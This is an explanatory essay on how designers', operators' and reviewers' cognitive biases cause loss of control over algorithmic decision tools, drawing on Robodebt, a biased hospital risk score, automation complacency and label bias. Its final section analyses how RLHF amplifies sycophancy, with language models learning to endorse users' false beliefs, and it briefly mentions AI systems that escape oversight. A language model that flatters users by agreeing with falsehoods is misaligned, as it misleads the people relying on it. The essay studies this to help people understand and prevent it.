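# How the cognitive weaknesses of designers, operators and users lead to loss of control over algorithmic tools

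## Control of an algorithmic tool and the people it depends on

An algorithmic tool is software that makes or recommends decisions about cases, such as which benefit claims to pay or which defendants to release before trial. Programmers write the rules of some tools by hand; in others, a learning procedure extracts the rules from records of past decisions. Either way, people choose the tool's goal, label its examples, write and test its code, review its output and decide when to switch it off. An organisation loses control of a tool when it can no longer get the results it wanted from it, or can no longer correct or stop it in time. Often the software runs exactly as its code specifies, and the loss of control starts with a predictable human mistake that nobody around the tool was in a position to catch.

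Control of an algorithmic tool depends on people in four roles. The designer is anyone who sets the tool's goal, data, code or tests, including the manager who writes the specification. The operator is the organisation, or its staff, that runs the tool and answers for its decisions. The reviewer sees the tool's recommendation on a case and can accept or overrule it. The affected person is the claimant, defendant or patient whom the decision concerns, who tends to know the facts of the case best and to have the least power over the tool. One person can hold more than one role. For example, a manager who commissioned a tool may also decide whether to withdraw it, and so has to assess her own earlier judgement.

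### Bias, random error and misuse

A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that leans the same way across people or cases, so that it does not average out. Suppose several caseworkers estimate one claimant's monthly income. Each estimate equals the true income plus *b* plus *e*, where *b* is the same for every caseworker and *e* differs from one to the next and centres on zero. Average the estimates of *n* caseworkers and the typical size of the *e* part shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The *b* part stays as large as it was, however many caseworkers join in. Random error is *e* and bias is *b*. (Averaging rescues only the estimate. A family that loses its benefit through a random slip gets nothing back when another family gains by one.)

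Which safeguards work depends on whether reviewers' errors are independent or shared. If two reviewers each miss one in five of a tool's wrong recommendations, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in twenty-five. If the same habit of thought misleads both, they will miss the same ones, and the second reviewer will add salary costs without catching more errors.

Deliberate misuse is a separate problem from bias. Someone who misuses a tool knows that the outcome is wrong, or does not care, and the remedies are penalties, restricted access and audit trails. A biased person means to get the answer right and would usually accept a correction, so the remedy is to provide the correction while it can still change the outcome. Some cases fall between the two, such as a manager who would rather not find out whether a money-saving tool is wrong.

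### What it means to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of control, which is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that come true without any action, such as the sun rising, and success by luck, such as winning the lottery. Control is also relative to who has it and at what level. A programmer may have full control over whether the software runs to specification while the agency that bought it has lost control over whether people receive the right amount of money.

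The definition sets no fixed thresholds for "plausibly" and "reliably", leaving them to whoever sets the goal. This lets it cover both a thermostat and a government department, but it also lets an operator declare itself in control simply by lowering the thresholds. Anyone who applies the definition to a tool should write down what error rate is tolerable, and for whom, before looking at the results.

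To be in control, an organisation must meet four requirements. It must be able to set goals and reset them when they fail. It must sense, decide and intervene in a loop, so that each round of sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. It must have enough capacity to respond to whatever happens. And the smaller goals its parts pursue must serve the larger one.

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed on all of them. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments made to welfare recipients since the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme began in 2015 and relied heavily on income averaging. The Commission found that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the rules on calculating income.

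The loop failed at sensing, because averaging people's annual income misstated what they earned each fortnight. A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefit for the other half. Her annual income of A$13,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, comes to A$500 in each, so she appears to have had undeclared income while on benefit. *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, in ANU Reporter, reports that Peter Whiteford, a social security expert at the Australian National University, concluded that the process assumed stable earnings throughout the year for many people whose earnings varied. In Austaxpolicy, he pointed to people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

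This is bias in the strict sense, because the errors affected the same sort of person every time. Chin and colleagues make the same distinction using the example of a bus company that plans its routes from the data of people who use its timetable app. Random gaps in the data would do limited harm, but the missing passengers are mostly elderly, and the company cuts the routes they ride. Such gaps come from a familiar human weakness, as when people on regular salaries easily assume that a regular salary is normal.

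The capacity to control the tool was also lacking. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do in practice. An office whose staff have the legal power to overrule a tool but never use it has only the first kind of capacity. Chin and colleagues take the capacity requirement from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs responses as varied as the disturbances it meets. A caseworker can ask for payslips or recognise a summer job, whereas an averaging rule has one response to every earnings history. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that automation "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

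The likely weakness here is overconfidence about how much of the work a tool can do, and it also appears outside government. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven minutes for human staff. Managers assumed the gain on routine queries would apply to all queries. Service on unusual cases got much worse, and the company went back to hiring people.

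Alignment failed because the scheme was a budget measure. Recovering money was supposed to serve the larger purpose of paying people what the law entitles them to, and Whiteford found averaging inconsistent with social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. When a number stands in for a purpose, people come to treat the number as the purpose. Stricter rules for staff do not fix this by themselves. Chin and colleagues point out that the more strictly an organisation binds its parts to one goal, the less freedom those parts have to respond to unforeseen cases.

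A bad design became a long disaster because the government failed to reset the goal. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's prudential regulator, records that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight inquiries took place in those years, and that a tribunal struck down averaging in numerous individual rulings. The state had this information, but people who have put money and reputation into a course of action tend to see bad news as a reason to adjust it and seldom as a reason to end it.

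These documents establish that the failures happened, but the weakness behind each one is inferred, and some of the conduct may be better classed as misuse. The four requirements also overlap, as Chin and colleagues accept. Averaging, for example, could count as bad sensing or as a misaligned goal. Their paper is conceptual and illustrates its argument with cases, not experiments, so its framework is useful for finding where control failed but does little to predict how often it will fail.

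### The narrower control problem

Human-factors researchers, who study people working with machines in cockpits, on ships and in industrial plants, use "the control problem" in a narrower sense, to mean the tendency of a person supervising a reliable automatic system to become complacent, over-rely on its output or defer to it too readily. The problem arises with tools that are right most of the time but still wrong often enough to matter. People keep watching a tool that fails constantly, and there is little need to supervise one that almost never fails.

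The problem has four parts. The first is that people can process only so much information at once. Operators often adopt a tool because people cannot weigh so many factors so quickly, and then ask a person to judge whether the tool weighed them correctly. Supervising high-frequency trading software is an extreme case, since thousands of trades may go through while the supervisor is still working out what went wrong with one.

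The second limit is attention. Even highly motivated people can watch a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour before their attention declines. The third is attitude. After a long run of correct outputs, the supervisor starts to assume that the tool is infallible and stops looking for failures (complacency), or lets the output replace other evidence (automation bias). The last is skill. People who no longer do a task lose the ability to do it, and with it the ability to see that someone or something else has done it badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

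The parts of this problem reinforce one another. A reviewer who cannot follow how a tool reached its output has few grounds to challenge it, and so trusts it more easily. Researchers in this tradition doubt that anything can remove the tendency to trust tools too much. They propose to work around it by using tools too weak to make anyone complacent, dividing the decision between person and machine, or waiting for near-perfect tools.

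Public debate about AI is dominated by a different kind of loss of control. Most writing on that subject, as Chin and colleagues note, concerns a highly capable system whose goals conflict with those of its makers and which escapes or undermines their oversight. A benefits tool does not resist correction. Somebody with authority could stop it at any time, but that person does not know there is a problem, does not look for one or does not want to stop the tool. One of the main conclusions Chin and colleagues reach is therefore that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Containment is a natural response to a system that resists control, but it does not help an office whose staff have stopped checking.

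### Why one human error matters more inside a tool

Control of an algorithmic tool depends on people at every stage of its life. Their cognitive weaknesses produce systematic errors, and the tool repeats an error in every case where it applies. Control therefore requires safeguards designed on the assumption that people will make these errors.

The first premise holds even for a tool that decides without a reviewer, because automation moves human judgement to an earlier point. Robodebt took the caseworker out of the decision, which then depended entirely on the judgement of the people who chose income averaging.

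Evidence from the courts supports the second premise. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting pretrial misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The estimate covers one city and one kind of decision, and it leaves open whether the remaining judges err only at random. It is still enough for the premise, because an operator who cannot tell which of its people make systematic mistakes, or in which direction, has to plan for such mistakes.

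The third premise is that once a designer builds a mistaken rule into a tool, the tool applies it to everyone who fits the rule. A caseworker who follows a mistaken rule misjudges only her own cases, and her colleagues may follow a different rule or the right one. Chin and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities that used automated risk flags between 2013 and 2019 wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

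The conclusion follows from these premises only if care and good intentions are not enough, which the argument assumes without stating. If reminding people to be careful eliminated bias, special safeguards would be unnecessary. Studies of people who monitor machines suggest that reminders are not enough, since complacency affects experts about as much as novices and mostly persists after training. There is less direct evidence that the same is true of designers.

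Seventy years of evidence that formulas often judge better than people do counts against the whole argument. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl opened the debate by comparing clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical ones, and the statistical forecasts usually did as well or better. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated bail decisions that followed a machine-learning model instead of the judge. In the simulation, crime fell by up to about a quarter with no more people in jail, or jailing fell by up to about two-fifths with no more crime. One reason is that the model gives the same output for the same case characteristics. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government digest of the study, notes that a defendant's demeanour may sway a judge, and that decisions may differ between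 courtrooms or between two defendants before the same judge.

The bail result is hard to establish because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if free, so the researchers had to estimate it. Judges may also care about things that the model does not predict. Some other tools in use perform less well. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task, according to *Psychological AI*. That comparison depends on the test conditions, however. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the original experiment and again found people and algorithms about level, but the algorithms were more accurate in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially wide when participants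 got no immediate feedback, and algorithms also did better than people when the case information was richer. A courtroom is closer to those conditions, as judges rarely learn at once whether they were right.

So the objection holds on average, and we can't treat unaided human decisions as the safe default. The second premise even supports the objection, since a consistent rule is an improvement if it is less biased than human judgment. But the conclusion still stands, because a good average reveals little about where the remaining errors fall or whether anyone will find them. The objection does add the condition that a safeguard must correct more errors than it introduces, since anyone who can overrule a tool can also overrule it when it is right.

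A hypothetical benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month. A tool recommends a decision on each claim, and caseworkers review the recommendations. The tool is wrong on 300 claims, all from the 1,500 claimants with irregular earnings. Suppose, for this comparison only, that caseworkers without the tool would get 5% of claims wrong, both for these claimants and for the rest.

| Claimants | Claims a month | Wrong, caseworkers alone | Wrong, tool alone |
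|---|---|---|---|
| Steady earnings | 8,500 | 425 | 0 |
| Irregular earnings | 1,500 | 75 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 300 |

The tool prevents 200 wrong decisions a month, as Meehl's successors would expect, but it also raises an irregular earner's chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 20%. By Chin and colleagues' definition, an office using the tool is in control if its goal is fewer errors overall, but has lost control if its goal is that no group of claimants should face an error rate above 5%.

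Staff will see little in their daily work to alert them to the problem. The tool is right 97 times in 100, and a reviewer who happens to handle only steady earners will never see it fail. If nobody corrects the errors, and the office takes as long to change course as the Australian government did between the end of 2016 and November 2019, the tool will make about 10,500 wrong decisions. If the office instead identifies the irregular earners and its caseworkers decide those claims at their old error rate, wrong decisions fall from 300 a month to 75. On these figures, identifying where the tool fails prevents slightly more wrong decisions than introducing the tool did.

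## Choosing what the tool will predict

A designer starts with an aim, such as giving extra nursing care to the patients who need it most, and has to turn it into a quantity that exists in records before a computer can use it. No record contains a patient's need for care, but insurers hold every patient's medical bills, so the designer may build a tool that predicts bills and rank patients by the prediction. The bills are then a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer cares about. In a tool that learns from data, the quantity it learns to predict is called the target or label. A mistake in choosing the proxy is hard to find later because the usual accuracy tests compare the tool's predictions with the proxy, not the aim.

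### Why designers pick the wrong quantity

In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described attribute substitution, in which someone faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. In one survey they cited, students rated their happiness and reported how many dates they had recently been on. The two answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because thinking about their dates led students to judge their whole lives by them.

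Design teams may also mistake a proxy for the thing it stands for, but this is only an inference, because they have months to think. Few designers would say that medical spending is the same as illness. The confusion probably becomes more common as the score passes from one person to the next. The analyst who built the tool knows that it predicts spending, but a hospital manager receives a "risk score" and takes it for a measure of how ill the patient is.

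Designers also tend to assume that other people live much as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Robodebt required people to account for earnings from up to five years earlier. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's reproduction of much of the Commission's overview, notes that the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business. The scheme also relied on people having a current address on file and being able to use an online system. The department consulted no outside group with an interest in welfare, and such a group could have corrected these assumptions.

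Another weakness is assuming that the available data are relevant. Robodebt's planners compared tax records with benefit records, found 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, and seem to have concluded that they could recover a great deal of money. But a discrepancy does not prove an overpayment, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* points out that staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money.

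### Health cost in place of health need

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial tools to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The tool uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

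Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial tool this closely. This team had the scores, the label and the medical records of the same patients, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White, from 2013 to 2015. They could therefore test the tool against two different outcomes. For a score *R* and an outcome *Y*, they counted the tool as unbiased if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. When *Y* was cost, the tool roughly passed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. When *Y* was health, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol than White patients with the same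 score.

Both results can be true because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A tool that predicts cost accurately must therefore rank Black patients below equally ill White patients. Possible reasons for the spending gap include transport, work, child care, and mistrust or prejudice between doctors and patients, but the study did not separate their effects.

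To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatic selections rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This often-quoted figure relies on patients' actual health in the year concerned, which no tool could know in advance. An experiment with three new tools is therefore a better guide to what a designer can achieve. The researchers trained the tools in the same way, each on a different label, and tested them on patients held back from training. The table gives the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each tool's predictions.

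| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, although none of the tools used race as an input. The patients selected this way accounted for a smaller share of spending, which matters if the aim is to save money. That was one purpose of the programmes, so predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall.

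Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulated random draw from patients with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used existing records and did not follow what happened to patients. In 2019 the partners hoped to include a better label in a future version.

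The study has influenced guidance and law. In 2021 Obermeyer, Mullainathan and others published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which tells organisations to list the algorithms they use and compare what each one predicts with what it should predict. A 2024 US federal rule prohibits healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through decision-support tools.

### The averaging rule in Robodebt

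In the health case, the designers chose a defensible proxy and nobody had checked it against health. Robodebt's designers had written warnings about theirs. Before the scheme, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only prompted a review, in which an officer contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation into six people connected with the scheme, sets out what replaced this:

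1. The department obtained the person's annual employment income from the tax office.
2. Software divided that income evenly across the fortnights of the year.
3. The software compared each average with the income the person had reported for that fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person failed to do so, the department demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

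Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in half a year, at 2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives 26,000 / 26 = 1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose the benefit is 600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 150. With no income she is entitled to the full 600. With an income of 1,000 she would be entitled to 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 175. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 425 a fortnight, or 5,525 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to 6,077.50.

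According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the software often averaged earnings over whatever period of employment the employer had given. With the right dates, it would have assigned the woman 2,000 in each fortnight she worked and nothing afterwards, and no debt would have appeared. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

The errors also don't cancel out. Anyone whose earnings vary has at least one fortnight below their own average, and an honest report for that fortnight looks like under-reporting, but a fortnight above the average earns no credit at step three. Peter Whiteford's analysis of the department's data, described in ANU Reporter, found that almost no recipients had completely stable earnings.

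*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reports that in late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law, which based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

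The department had another warning from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. Averaging, which was supposed to be the fallback, was therefore likely to decide most cases. The department did not evaluate the pilots properly, and in September 2016 it went from a trial of about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. According to its own figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

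The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Ministers defended it instead, as institutions often defend faulty systems they have committed to. An in-house lawyer wrote new advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the 2014 advice, officials told him that the department had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* calls that explanation untrue. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. Whiteford raised the problem the same year, and told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that". Averaging continued until after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of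 it were unlawful.

Some of this was deliberate deception rather than cognitive weakness. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities and judged the admissible evidence insufficient for prosecution. Better methods for choosing a proxy do not stop people from lying about it, but a written record makes the lie easier to expose.

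A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The New Daily (2023) reports that a similar sum was actually recovered. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably a wider count. A class action ended in 2020 with a settlement that The New Daily puts at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government announced a second settlement, subject to court approval, that would pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

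### Where bias in a computer system comes from

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguish three kinds of bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designer's attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware and software, or from forcing human matters into a form that a computer can process. Emergent bias appears during use, when the users or their circumstances no longer match the design.

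Tools that predict crime can have pre-existing bias. Police record more crime among groups they watch more closely, so a tool that predicts recorded crime reproduces the extra scrutiny. People who judge the examples can also bias the labels. The health-cost tool is harder to classify as a case of pre-existing or technical bias. Unequal spending existed long before the tool, but it affected the ranking only because a designer chose spending as the label. Friedman and Nissenbaum count bias from this kind of step, turning "need" into a number, as technical.

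Robodebt's matching of employers' names had a straightforward technical bias. When a match failed, the software could count the same earnings twice, which always overstated people's income. The bias in averaging is harder to classify. Using an annual figure to answer a question about fortnightly income is a technical problem, but people who take a regular salary for granted may also have found averaging easier to accept.

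Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrate emergent bias with the American programme that matches new doctors with hospital posts. Its designers worked in the early 1950s, when few medical graduates were women and couples seldom applied together. As more couples applied, the procedure put them at a disadvantage. Robodebt sent its letters to the address on file, which works for people who currently receive a benefit but fails for people who left the system years ago and have since moved. Robodebt's designers created this mismatch at the start by extending the checks to past years, whereas the matching programme's bias emerged as society changed.

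The categories still help operators decide whether to look in the data and the choice of target, in the code, or in the population after release. If a problem fits two categories, the operator should look in both places. For example, Robodebt's programmers could have corrected every name match and the system would still have sent out false debts.

### A procedure for choosing a proxy

A designer can catch much of this before anyone writes code, in five steps:

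1. Write down the aim without mentioning any data. For the hypothetical benefits office, it is to pay each claimant what the law allows on the income they had that fortnight.
2. List several candidate proxies, including some that would require new data.
3. Compare each candidate with an independent measure of the aim, separately for each group of people.
4. Name the people whom the chosen proxy would misjudge, and decide how the office will handle their cases.
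5. Record who may change the target, and what evidence would oblige that person to reconsider it.

Suppose the office considers two proxies, annual income divided by 26 and the claimant's latest payslip. Caseworkers collect full earnings records for a sample of claims and work out the correct decision on each. The table applies each proxy's error rates in that sample to the office's 10,000 monthly claims.

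| Proxy | Wrong, steady earners (8,500) | Wrong, irregular earners (1,500) | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income / 26 | 0 (0%) | 300 (20%) | 300 |
| Latest payslip | 255 (3%) | 90 (6%) | 345 |

An office that looked only at the total would choose the annual figure. If the office wanted no group to face an error rate above 5%, it could not use either figure for everyone and would still need caseworkers to decide the irregular earners' claims.

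The sample must include enough claims from each group. The margin of error on an error rate *p* from *n* claims is roughly ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A random sample of 200 claims would include only about 30 irregular earners, and if the observed error rate among them were 20%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%. If the office sampled 200 irregular earners and observed the same rate, the range would narrow to about 14% to 26%.

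The health-cost study supports the third step, because only a comparison with health revealed the gap. Much of the rest follows recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). It advised agencies to document the assumptions and data behind each compliance measure, record which vulnerable people a programme may affect, consult advocacy bodies beforehand, and open business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. These recommendations draw on one failure, and nobody has yet shown by experiment that offices which follow them choose better proxies. The fifth step is there because the lawyers who could see Robodebt's flaw had no power to change the rule, and the Cabinet, which had that power, received a proposal that did not mention averaging.

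Every proxy is imperfect, but the errors differ in size and fall on different people, so choosing a proxy carefully does more than exchange one error for another. In the experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues, all three labels were defensible and predicted one another's outcomes fairly well, yet the Black share of the top group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7%, depending on the label.

The objection applies more strongly to the independent measure, which is also a proxy. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, so it probably understates illness among people who see doctors less often. If so, the true gap in the health study was larger than the measured gap. An imperfect second measure can still expose a bad proxy if it does not share the proxy's main fault. Checking predicted cost against actual cost could not have revealed unequal access to care, because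 unequal access affects both figures.

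## Collecting human judgements and writing the code

A tool that learns from data needs examples of whatever the designer has chosen to predict. An insurer already has records of medical bills, but for many other targets, people have to create the examples by making judgements. A caseworker may read an old claim and label it as correctly or wrongly decided. For a language model, a program that generates text, people compare its answers, and the designer trains it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. These judgements reflect the knowledge of the people who made them, along with any mistakes or tastes they share.

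### Three labellers and one misconception

Suppose the benefits office asks three caseworkers to label each of 10,000 old claims, and keeps the majority verdict. Each caseworker is wrong on 10% of the claims. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or all three of them slip on the same claim:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That gives 280 wrong labels. If all the errors instead come from one misconception, such as the belief that a summer job counts as income for the whole year, the three caseworkers mislabel the same 1,000 claims, and the majority is wrong as often as one caseworker working alone. The table also includes a case in which half of each caseworker's errors come from the misconception and the other half are independent.

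| Caseworkers' errors | Wrong majority labels | Claims on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 280 (2.8%) | 73% |
| Half shared | 576 (5.8%) | 86% |
| All shared | 1,000 (10%) | 100% |

An office that judged its labels by how often the caseworkers agreed would rate the worst set of labels highest. In the half-shared case, even a hundred caseworkers would mislabel 5% of the claims, so the office would do better to check a sample of labels against full earnings records or include labellers who learned the rules elsewhere.

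### Correcting labels that a machine suggests

Labelling from scratch is slow, so organisations often let software suggest each label and ask people to correct it. But every labeller then sees the same suggestion, so people who would have made independent errors can end up making the same ones.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment on this kind of work with 2,784 online workers. Each worker looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, so that they could control where the errors fell. They varied three things at random:

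- whether a worker who rejected a figure had to supply the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75

They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, but this small advantage disappeared in a regression that controlled for the other conditions and the workers' characteristics. The extra typing therefore affected the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. The balance between these mistakes could be quite different in an office where the software is nearly always right, since more than half of the scored suggestions in the experiment were wrong.

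Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference, but workers' attitudes to AI did predict over-acceptance. Some workers had completed an apparently unrelated survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

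Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, however, so something correlated with scepticism may explain the result. They also had survey answers from only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers. The others, recruited without a survey, performed much like the AI enthusiasts, and an office that hires labellers in the ordinary way may get similar people. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, which is a reason not to let them check their own systems alone.

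Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules. Ten tables are too few to make these rates precise, but their order should worry a benefits office, because an averaged income copied correctly from the tax record would look fine to anyone checking for typing mistakes.

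The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. If an office retrains its tool on the labels that people approved, the errors they missed become training examples.

### How a preference becomes a habit

Language models learn from ratings through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline it runs as follows:

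1. The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better of two answers.
3. A learning procedure fits a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score *r*, so that differences in score match the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).
4. Further training makes high-scoring answers more frequent, with a penalty that keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started.

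The data record which answer the rater chose but not why. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, are longer or read fluently, those traits raise an answer's score.

How much this changes the language model depends on how much pressure step 4 puts on it to score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the process mathematically. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes, even when it is false. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where β measures the pressure to score well, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

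In a simplified example, a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, whichever two answers they compare. The difference in score between the two kinds of answer is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β.

| Pressure β | Agreement if raters prefer it 60% of the time | If they are indifferent | If they prefer it 40% of the time |
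|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 30% | 22% |
| 4 | 68% | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 96% | 30% | 1% |

A mild preference among raters becomes something the model does almost every time. Designers can get a similar effect without further training by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. In the example, choosing among four answers would produce agreement 76% of the time, since the user sees a correction only if all four answers are corrections. Real answers differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect.

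Shapira and colleagues show that the strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average score favours correction even though agreement wins most of the comparisons. When training optimises heavily for the score, however, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and a few unusually appealing flattering ones can reverse the result. If the untrained model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little such agreement to amplify.

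Even when ratings come from people on both sides of a question, a model can still learn to agree with users who hold opposite views, because raters prefer answers that match what the user has just said.

The researchers tested the argument by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they produced 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, the chosen answers endorsed the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

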